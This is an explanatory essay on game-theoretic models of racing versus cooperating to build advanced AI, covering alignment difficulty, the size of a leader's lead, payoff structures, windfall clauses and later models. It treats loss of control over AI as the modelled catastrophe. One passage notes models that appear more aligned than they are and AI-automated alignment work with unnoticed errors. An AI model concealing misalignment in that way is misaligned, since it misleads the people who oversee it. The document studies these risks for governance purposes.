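# Racing or cooperating on advanced AI: how alignment difficulty and the size of the lead decide which is safer

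## What is being compared, and which terms do the models use?

Companies in several countries, with growing interest from their governments, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive work. Some hope to go on to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed humans. Many of the people involved want to hurry because they fear that a rival will get there first and use its AI to dominate whoever came second. But they also fear that humans will lose control of a very capable AI, a catastrophe that would harm its builder along with everyone else, and this gives them a reason not to rush. Since 2013, researchers have used game theory and decision analysis to work out when one fear should outweigh the other.

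A government or company developing advanced AI can race, which means working at full speed and doing less safety work in order to be first. It can also slow down, either alone or under an agreement that covers its rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the American choice as between a US-led project, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and a system of international control that includes China.

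On 4 June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have since signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Few people argue that one developer should slow down alone. According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, Anthropic has said it worries that less cautious actors would use the break to catch up.

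### Alignment difficulty and the lead

How good each option is depends mostly on two things. The first is how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If alignment is easy, even a hasty developer's AI will probably do what was intended, and the main remaining concern is who wins the race. If alignment is very hard, a developer who wins by rushing will probably cause a catastrophe.

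The second factor is the lead, the distance between the front-runner and the next competitor. A front-runner who is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first. At parity, where the lead is close to zero, spending the same six months may let the rival finish first.

Calling alignment "hard" can mean that it takes a long time, or that it often fails however much time is spent on it. If alignment works reliably after a year of extra effort, a leader with an 18-month lead can do all of the work and win safely, while a leader with a three-month lead can't. If careful effort instead fails one time in three and nobody knows how to improve on that, even the 18-month lead helps very little. Difficulty of the first kind can be a reason to build up a bigger lead, and difficulty of the second kind can be a reason not to build advanced AI at all.

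*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar distinction in measurable terms. Effort to target is the training data or computing power needed to push a model's rate of violations below a set limit. The alignment tax is the capability the model loses in the process. Undetected failures, which are separate from both, place no initial burden on the developer but make the model appear more aligned than it is.

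*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) contrasts two ways that handing alignment research over to AI systems can fail. Researchers may find no solution and know it, or they may produce convincing work with errors that neither humans nor AIs spot. The difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to race, because a developer who knows it has no solution can at least use its lead to wait, while one who wrongly believes it has a solution will see no reason to.

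The two kinds of difficulty are connected, because spending more can lower the chance of failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares safety techniques by how they could fail. The cheap ones, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, share almost all of their failure modes, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. Two expensive approaches avoid those failure modes in theory, but private labs are unlikely to pay for them while the labs fear falling behind. This is a conceptual comparison and not a test, but it shows how a race could increase the risk of failure by making labs less willing to bear the cost of safety.

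Nobody knows how difficult alignment is in either sense. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus and quotes Anthropic's range of "very easy to impossible". Modellers therefore pick a value and vary it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) define a safety level as the probability that the winner's AI does not cause a catastrophe. They set it at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. They chose the implied 15 percent risk by judgement, drawing on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad.

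In the model's formulas, the same 15 percent also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so making racing riskier also makes it faster. The model therefore can't represent a world in which skipping safety work saves hardly any time but is still very dangerous.

### The outcomes

Most models include some or all of four outcomes. In a safe win, one's own side builds the AI first and keeps it under control. In a safe loss, the rival does. The other two outcomes are catastrophe and nobody building the AI. The winner's advantage is how much better a safe win is than a safe loss.

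The accounting varies considerably between, for example, the model of Roussel and colleagues, a paper from the research organisation RAND, and the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace.

| Outcome | Roussel and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues | *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* |
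|---|---|---|---|
| Safe win | 1 | A | a gain |
| Safe loss | 1 − W, with W from 0 to 1 | B | a loss as large as the gain |
| Catastrophe | −C | a cost c, taken off both sides' payoffs | a separate "doom" payoff |
| Nobody builds | does not occur | does not occur | 0 |

W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 a safe loss is worth nothing, and at W = 0 it makes no difference who wins. C, the harm from a catastrophe, can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can be worse than a safe win is good. A government that thinks subjugation by its rival is as bad as losing control of AI is in effect setting W at 1 and C at 0. Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether that view is sensible.

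Abraham and colleagues combine the chance of disaster and its severity into a single cost, c. Both countries incur this cost whenever at least one of them accelerates, even if the careful country reaches advanced AI first.

### One matrix, several games

Two sides with two choices each make four combinations. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
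|---|---|---|
| Own side restrains itself | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Own side races | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In models of AI races, each letter usually stands for an average over the outcomes above, weighted by their probability. T, for instance, combines a good chance of a safe win with some chance of catastrophe.

A choice is dominant if it is the best one whatever the other side does. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. Finding either takes just two comparisons. If the rival restrains itself, compare R with T. If the rival races, compare S with P. Comparing R with P then shows whether the two sides would rather both hold back or both race. Shuffle the order of the four letters and the same matrix becomes a different game:

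| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (R, S, T, P) | Best choice | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 0, 4, 2 | race, whatever the rival does | both race, though both would prefer joint restraint |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | 5, 0, 3, 1 | do what the rival does | both restrain themselves, or both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 2, 0, 4, 3 | race, whatever the rival does | both race, and both prefer it |
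| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 5, 1, 3, 0 | restraint, whatever the rival does | both restrain themselves |

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game. The remaining combination, T > R with S > P, is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to race only if the other does not.

The numbers in the first two rows come from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn one game into the other by changing three payoffs. They start with the prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be how supporters of racing see the situation. They first lower P from 2 to 1, because a mutual race is more dangerous than those supporters allow. They then lower T from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain the dominance it hopes for, and raise R from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They warn that only the order of the numbers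 matters.

The first step does not change the game. With T at 4 and R at 3, racing remains dominant however bad the mutual race becomes, as long as holding back while the rival races is worse still. The two sides escape the prisoner's dilemma when R rises above T. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the added danger only to the case where both sides race, but a lone racer can also lose control of its AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same probability of catastrophe to T, S and P, so a high enough risk lowers T below R even without a bonus for cooperating.

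Deadlock gets less attention than it deserves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper on a laboratory version of the race, uses per-round payoffs of 2.4 for T, 2 for P, 1 for R and 0.6 for S, so two unsafe players do better in each round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding an accident. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected score once the accumulated risk of an accident passes about 13 percent. An accident in this game harms only the player who took the risk, so it is milder than a shared catastrophe.

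Harmony is the most demanding case because it requires a side to hold back even while its rival races. Holding back then makes sense only if the danger a second racer adds outweighs the disadvantage that side would avoid by racing. In the essay's basic model, this is true only when catastrophe is certain. The condition would be easier to meet if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

A verbal description of a situation seldom settles the order of the payoffs. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model match 604 strategic risks to six standard games, and the average risk fitted three of them. Their instructions told the model to be generous, which inflates the figure. Still, two people could easily model the same AI race as different games, and people still disagree about which game fits. Abraham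 and colleagues derive both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game from one payoff table just by changing the size of c.

### What "cooperation" means

R is the payoff for mutual restraint, which means different things in different models. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, it means that nobody builds ASI and the world stays as it was. Katzke and Futerman likewise mean a verified agreement not to pursue an ASI project. In Abraham and colleagues' model, exactly one country always ends up with AGI, and cooperation only means developing it at the slower and safer pace.

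Roussel and colleagues write about a moratorium, but in their appendix two states that pause still finish the race, and one of them wins it safely. At parity, that outcome is worth 1 − W/2 to each side, or 0.65 if W is 0.7. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss both a joint decision not to build AGI and safety rules that don't limit capability, but they use a single payoff of 5 for both. The 2026 petition fits the slower-and-safer reading because it calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

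This can change the answer completely. Take some invented payoffs: 1 for a safe win, 0.2 for a safe loss (the loser gets some of the benefits), −2 for a catastrophe and 0 if nobody builds. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a racer always beats a rival who holds back, and two racers have equal chances. Then:

- T = 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55
- P = 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.21
- S = 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 2 = −0.13

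Even with the same technology and rivalry, the type of game depends on what cooperation means. If it means that nobody builds, R is 0, which is below P, so the game is a deadlock and both sides would rather race than cooperate. If it means a slower AGI with no risk of catastrophe and equal chances of winning, R is 0.6, which is above T, so the game is an assurance game.

The difference comes from the value assigned to losing safely. If a safe loss is worth −1, as bad as a win is good, then R is 0 on both readings, because a coin toss between 1 and −1 is worth 0 on average, the same as nothing happening. Both versions are then a prisoner's dilemma. The essay assumes this value but notes that with a milder loss and a low risk of catastrophe, the game can become a deadlock.

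The two readings also differ on whether a side that holds back alone can win. It cannot if restraint means not building, but it might if restraint means building more slowly. In the low-uncertainty version of the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races wins 18 percent of the time if the two are level, and 82 percent if it leads by 0.3 on the model's capability scale.

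## Why do developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close?

Each precaution a developer takes in a race lowers its chance of winning, but makes winning more valuable by lowering the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off, and much of the later work on AI races extends or disputes its model. When the teams in the model know each other's capabilities, a winner with a small lead takes few precautions. Its safety level equals its lead divided by how much its closest rival minds losing, up to a maximum of full safety.

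### The model

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers talent, money and whatever else makes it fast. Chance sets c anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are:

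- 1 for a team that wins safely
- 1 − e for a team whose rival wins safely
- 0 for every team if there is a catastrophe

Enmity, written e, is how much more a team values its own safe win than a rival's, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0 and its own safe win is worth 1. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. All teams have the same e.

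A team's safety level s is subtracted from its capability c, and full safety takes away one unit of capability. A team with a lead of 1 could therefore take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is close to 0, skimping is almost the only way to get ahead, and in equilibrium the teams take no precautions.

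A team with no rivals would choose full safety, since it would win with any score. All of the risk in the model therefore comes from competition. Competing teams still have a reason to take some precautions, because winning is worth nothing to a team that has taken none. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if safety had only drawbacks, no team would choose it, with or without a race.

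### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose e is 0.8 and two teams both know that the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader takes full precautions, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. That gives the laggard an expected payoff of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 for letting the leader win safely, so it cuts its safety level. The leader can then win again by cutting its own slightly, and the laggard responds by cutting further. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect.

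The cuts stop when winning is no longer worth it to the laggard. If the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, the laggard can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard is indifferent when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and e at 0.8, that is 25 percent. The laggard would have to set its own safety level below 5 percent to win, for a payoff of at most 0.05. It can get 0.05 by losing, because there is a 25 percent chance that the leader's AI is safe, which is worth 0.2 to the laggard. A lead of 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 50 percent, and a lead of 0.8 or more raises it to 100 percent.

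Δ/e is the most safety the leader can have in equilibrium, but there are equilibria with less. If the laggard takes fewer precautions than it would want if it won, the leader must also take fewer to stay ahead, and neither can then gain by changing its choice alone. At a lead of 0.2, for example, 22 percent safety for the leader and 2 percent for the laggard is also an equilibrium. It requires the laggard to choose a safety level that it would regret if it won, which is a good reason to prefer the solution that Armstrong and colleagues use.

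The e in this formula is the laggard's enmity. The leader's enmity doesn't affect the result, because the leader would rather win than lose at any e. If the two sides had different enmities, a leader with low enmity would still have to cut precautions when its rival's enmity was high.

### What the teams know about each other

The leader can choose Δ/e only if it knows Δ. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that don't even know their own (no information). They thought the no-information case was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

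With no information, all n teams pick the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a catastrophe more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

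Under private information, each team knows only its own capability. A weak team knows it will probably lose, and its low safety only hurts it if it wins, so it takes more risk. In equilibrium the most capable team still wins, and a team with capability c chooses safety s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), which is half its capability when n = 2 and e = 1.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of catastrophe. These are the results for two teams at e = 1:

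| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk at μ = 1 | Risk at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Own capability only | c/(1 + e(n − 1)) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 2/3 | 5/12 |

Knowing more about where the teams stand never lowers the risk here, and usually raises it. A team that doesn't know its position has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. In most of those situations, a small cut in safety wouldn't change who wins, so the team stays fairly careful. Teams that can see they are nearly level know that a small cut will decide the race, so they have more reason to make one.

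The extra safety from large leads doesn't offset the low safety in close races. At μ = 1, the average gap between two teams is 1/3, so the average safety level is 1/3 when everyone knows the gap and 1/2 when the teams have no information. At μ = 2 the average gap doubles, but some of it adds no safety, because a leader who is ahead by 1.5 can't be any safer than one who is ahead by 1.

Private information becomes much safer than public information as μ rises. Under private information, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Under public information, two evenly matched teams are just as dangerous when both are strong as when both are weak. With two teams and e = 1, raising μ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 8 to 2 percent under private information, but only from 23 to 12 percent under public information.

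The order can reverse when enmity (e) and μ are both low, making public information safer than private information. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent under public information and 78 percent under private information. A trailing team that doesn't much mind losing will stop competing once it sees that it is some way behind, but under private information it can't see the gap.

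Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should sometimes keep what they know secret, though they add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need. A more basic reason to be careful with this advice is that teams in the model learn only about capability. Each team already knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a catastrophe, so we can't use the result to decide whether developers should share evidence of danger. A lab that discovered its methods were riskier than it had thought might well take more precautions.

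The present situation is somewhere between the private and public cases. Rivals can try out each other's deployed models but often can't see the internal ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this gap in a different kind of race, where hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain.

### More teams and more enmity

Adding teams makes it more likely that the two best are close together. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five cuts it in half. Lower enmity works in the other direction. Halving e doubles the safety that a given lead buys, until it reaches the maximum. The formulas give these risks at μ = 2:

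| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Own capability only | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Having five teams removes most of the benefit of ignorance. Each team has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it is much less likely to bear the consequences of its own low safety, but cutting safety improves its chances of winning by as much as before.

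Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce the risk when information is private and μ is high. With more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak, and only weak teams take risks. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. At μ = 1, it rises from 56 to 72 percent. Armstrong and colleagues don't think this exception is of much practical use, because anyone who split up a team would have to make the parts forget what they knew about each other. They recommend encouraging teams to merge.

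In two economic models from 2026, more competitors also increase the danger, although the models represent safety differently. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs choose how much computing power to put into making models more capable, while safety work stays fixed. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. That share shrinks as the number of labs grows, so each lab races harder.

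Gan's result depends on the total danger staying the same when more labs do the same proportion of research. If every new lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each lab may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### Where alignment difficulty enters

The 2013 paper has no separate variable for alignment difficulty, but its unit of capability reflects it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If full safety becomes twice as hard to achieve and nothing else changes, every capability and every lead is half as large in the model's units, so harder alignment has the same effect as a smaller μ.

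Suppose a leader is six months ahead, full safety takes twelve months of extra work, and e is 0.8. The lead is then 0.5 in the model's units, and the leader's safety level is 63 percent. If full safety takes 24 months, the same lead gives a level of 31 percent. If it takes six months, the leader can do all of the work and still win with time to spare. In general, the leader is fully safe if its lead is at least e times the length of the work.

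This assumes that each extra bit of safety slows a developer by the same amount. If the early precautions slowed it less than the last ones, a small lead would allow more safety, because the laggard would gain less speed by dropping most of its precautions. Suppose a safety level of s reduced speed by s² instead of s, so that full safety still reduced it by 1. A lead of 0.2 at e = 0.8 would then give a safety level of 46 percent instead of 25 percent.

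However, developers in the model don't respond to a chance of failure that no amount of effort removes, because they can't decide not to build. If even full precautions work only two times in three, every payoff in the laggard's comparison shrinks by a third, so the leader still chooses Δ/e.

In the model, the risk always falls as alignment gets easier (as μ rises), which is an optimistic result. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, from the research group Modeling Cooperation, describes a later model of the trade-off between safety and performance in which companies can deploy systems that are just as risky after a breakthrough as before it. This could happen if, for example, developers used what they saved to go faster.

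### Sharing the prize

The greater the laggard's enmity, the fewer precautions the leader can take without being overtaken, so one way to reduce the risk is to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added this clause to the 2013 model to test whether firms would sign it and whether signing would make them more careful.

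The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. How firms feel about the donations depends on a second kind of enmity, written here as d. At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a catastrophe. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 − τd and each loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d). The donated part is worth the same to a firm whoever wins, so firms compete only for the part that the winner keeps. The effect on their choices is the same as if enmity had fallen from e to

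e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk of catastrophe without a clause is 23 percent, and each firm can expect a payoff of about 0.58 before it knows its capability. If both pledge the whole prize, they have nothing left to compete for, so both choose full safety. Each firm then gets 1 − d no matter who wins. Signing makes both better off as long as d is below about 0.4, so they need to value the donations only slightly more than a rival's success.

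Firms that know their capabilities don't have to pledge the whole prize. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.8, the leader's safety level was 25 percent. Suppose d is 0.4. A pledge of five sixths of the prize lowers the effective enmity to 0.2, which equals the lead, so the leader now chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and the laggard's rises from 0.05 to 0.53. The leader gains despite giving most of the prize away because a safe sixth of the prize, plus the value it places on the donations, is worth more to it than a one-in-four chance of the whole prize.

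In this second setting, a suitable pledge exists whenever d is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety level without the clause. The more dangerous the race, the less the firms need to value the donations. A leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe has no reason to sign, because the clause would cost it money without making it any safer. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get more signatures, since the talks might fail.

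Bova and colleagues address the problem of who signs first by having the clause take effect only if every competitor has joined. Making the winner pay is harder, because an AI that earns such a windfall might also give its owner the power to disrupt legal proceedings, a worry they take from the original proposal. They answer that firms would have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit, but such a way may not exist. The prize also has to be transferable. Profits are, and Bova and colleagues suggest market share or economic power as alternatives. If a government wants AI for military dominance, it is difficult to see how it could transfer five sixths of that dominance to others.

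### Limits of the model

Armstrong and colleagues deliberately set an upper limit on e to exclude teams that would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory. The limit still allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing. The payoff of 0 is only the bottom of a scale, so a team that thinks a catastrophe is vastly worse than a safe loss has a low e. Roussel and colleagues present their worse catastrophe as a departure from the 2013 model, but on that model's scale their payoffs give e = W/(1 + C). If W is 1 and a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good, e is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for full safety.

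In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others, and keeps it until someone wins. So a leader can't slow down when its AI starts to look dangerous, and a team that is behind can't respond to what the leader does. Fudenberg and Koh call the model static for this reason. In their own model, each firm can change its speed or pause at any time.

The teams can't make agreements either, although they would benefit greatly from one. At a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.8, the leader gets a payoff of 0.25 and the laggard gets 0.05. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.2. Only the laggard would be tempted to break the agreement, since the leader would already have the best outcome possible. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the equilibrium, especially when μ is low, but don't model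 them. *Racing to the precipice*, the journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), makes its policy advice conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models.

In the model, taking more precautions always slows a developer down, which might not be true of real AI systems. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, wrote that the model was probably too simple to fit reality well. He suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that safety and capability might support each other in systems that work closely with people over a long time. A developer would take a precaution that also improved its product, however close its rival was, because doing so wouldn't set it back in the race.

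The most extreme results come from the rule that the highest score always wins. Two teams with an e of 0.01 hardly care which of them succeeds, yet if one leads by 0.001, its safety level is only 10 percent. If they are level, it is zero, because the smallest cut in safety is always enough to win, and catastrophe is certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with one that allows for luck, so a slightly higher score gives only a slightly better chance of winning.

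## Does the link between close competition and low safety hold up?

In the 2013 model, two evenly matched teams take no precautions. Later models keep the trade-off between speed and safety but change how the race is won or what the teams can do. In most of them a close race does less harm, and in two it is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. The evidence from games, experiments and companies is much more limited than the theory. It fits the idea that developers take risks when they are behind, or when a rival takes risks, better than the idea that close competition alone makes them do so.

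### How much luck decides the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the payoffs and capabilities of the 2013 model for two states, but the state with the higher score (capability minus safety) is no longer certain to win. If its score is higher by d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 99 percent of the time if m is 50, 62 percent if m is 5 and 52 percent if m is 1.

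Suppose the states are level, know it, and both have safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, where e is enmity, so it gains mεes/4. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters in the half of cases where it wins, so it loses ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = 2/(me).

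As m grows without limit, s falls to zero, which is the 2013 result. But if e is 0.8, two level states choose 25 percent safety when m is 10, and full safety when m is 2.5 or less. Solving the same model for states that are not level gives the winner's average safety level, again with e at 0.8:

| Lead | Higher score always wins | m = 10 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 30% | 53% |
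| 0.4 | 50% | 44% | 61% |

A bigger lead makes the race safer in every column, so close competition still goes with low safety, but luck makes the link much weaker. Luck can also add some danger. At a lead of 0.4, the race with m at 10 is riskier than the one with no luck, because the laggard wins about a fifth of the time and has a safety level of only 23 percent.

Luck also changes the 2013 finding that rivals tend to take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. In an example with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Letting evenly matched states know how close they are does little harm if a small cut in safety barely changes who wins.

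Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as research becomes more predictable, using the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it less cautious whatever the value of m.

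### When the laggard can gamble

Teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) instead let two states wait and learn. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. Deploying can win the race, cause a catastrophe or simply fail, in which case the race continues. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a catastrophe, each 1 lower than in the 2013 model.

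If the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1, the laggard has only one version it could deploy, and that version is at the limit of what it understands. In one of the paper's examples, that version causes a catastrophe 11 percent of the time. If the laggard catches up before deploying, it can deploy an equally capable version with a risk of 1 percent.

Catching up makes the laggard far less dangerous if it was going to gamble anyway. If it wasn't, because it doesn't much mind losing or because its technology is too weak to win, catching up makes it more dangerous by giving it something worth deploying. Which case applies depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the laggard's technology. When that product is high, a gap is riskier than a tie. When it is intermediate, a tie is riskier. When it is very low, both states wait for level 3 and take no risk.

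Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases in which the cautious version carries little risk, the most capable version carries a moderate risk, and learning is either slow or fast. Their numerical calculations give similar results over a wider range. The pattern also holds with more than two states and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

The two models disagree because they give the laggard different options. In the 2013 model with known capabilities, the laggard never wins in equilibrium, so its low safety level never causes a catastrophe. In the other model, the laggard can end the race at any time with the technology it already has. When a leader pulls away from a previously equal rival, the danger may therefore rise for a while, because the rival becomes desperate before it falls far enough behind to give up.

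The same model casts doubt on another comforting assumption, that making AI safer always makes a race safer. Suppose both states are at level 2, enmity is 0.3, and each has a 25 percent chance per period of learning more. The weaker version causes a catastrophe 5 percent of the time and fails harmlessly half the time. The most capable version almost always works or causes a catastrophe. With these values, which come from one of the paper's examples, the model gives the following:

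| Risk each time a state deploys the most capable version | What the tied states deploy | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | the weaker version | 9% |
| 19% | the most capable version | 20% |
| 8% | the most capable version | 9% |

Safety research that cuts the risk from the most capable version from 22 to 19 percent more than doubles the danger of the race, because it makes that version just attractive enough to use. The research has to cut the risk to about 8 percent before the race is as safe as it was originally. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It doesn't happen when enmity is so high that both states would deploy the most capable version regardless, so any safety improvement helps in that case. Reducing enmity never raises the risk in their model, which makes it a more dependable remedy than closing the gap or modestly improving safety.

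### Who gets the computing power

Governments and cloud providers can influence a race by changing the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so luck matters a lot. More capable systems can also be harder to make safe. If a system's performance rises by 1 percent, its developer's odds of avoiding a disaster fall by θ percent.

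Cheaper computing power lets identical developers do more work on both performance and safety. Suppose that each grows with the square root of the computing power used for it, and that a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both. Its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power (1 − θ)/2. If θ is 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to 7.6 to 1. In this example, cheaper computing power makes the race safer when θ is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1. In general, the cut-off for θ is how well safety scales with computing power divided by how well performance does.

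θ also affects whether it is better to help the leader or the laggard. If one developer is better at turning computing power into performance and θ is high, a subsidy to that developer does less harm than the same subsidy to its rival. The better developer can afford to be more careful when its rival is further away, as in the 2013 model. If θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because a wider gap would push it to cut corners.

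When θ isn't too low, a small subsidy to one of two equal developers can reduce overall safety. A very large subsidy leaves the rival almost unable to compete, and the probability of a disaster falls towards zero. A modest lead can therefore be worse than no lead, even though an overwhelming lead is safest. The model by Stafford and colleagues shows the same pattern for a different reason. However, the result for very large subsidies depends on the developer caring only about winning. A developer that also profits from higher performance would have a reason to keep raising it even with no serious rival.

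In this model, helping the more careful developer often doesn't improve safety. If one developer thinks a disaster would be worse than its rival does, subsidizing the careful one can lead the other to cut its safety work sharply to keep up. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues examine, subsidizing the less careful developer improves safety more, because it relieves the pressure on the one most likely to respond to it. They found all these results by solving the model numerically at many parameter values, so there could be untested exceptions.

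### More competitors

An industry can have many firms without close competition between them, and the theory on how the number of firms affects safety is less settled than it first appears. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms increases the risk. Firms in the model expect to benefit from achieving AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

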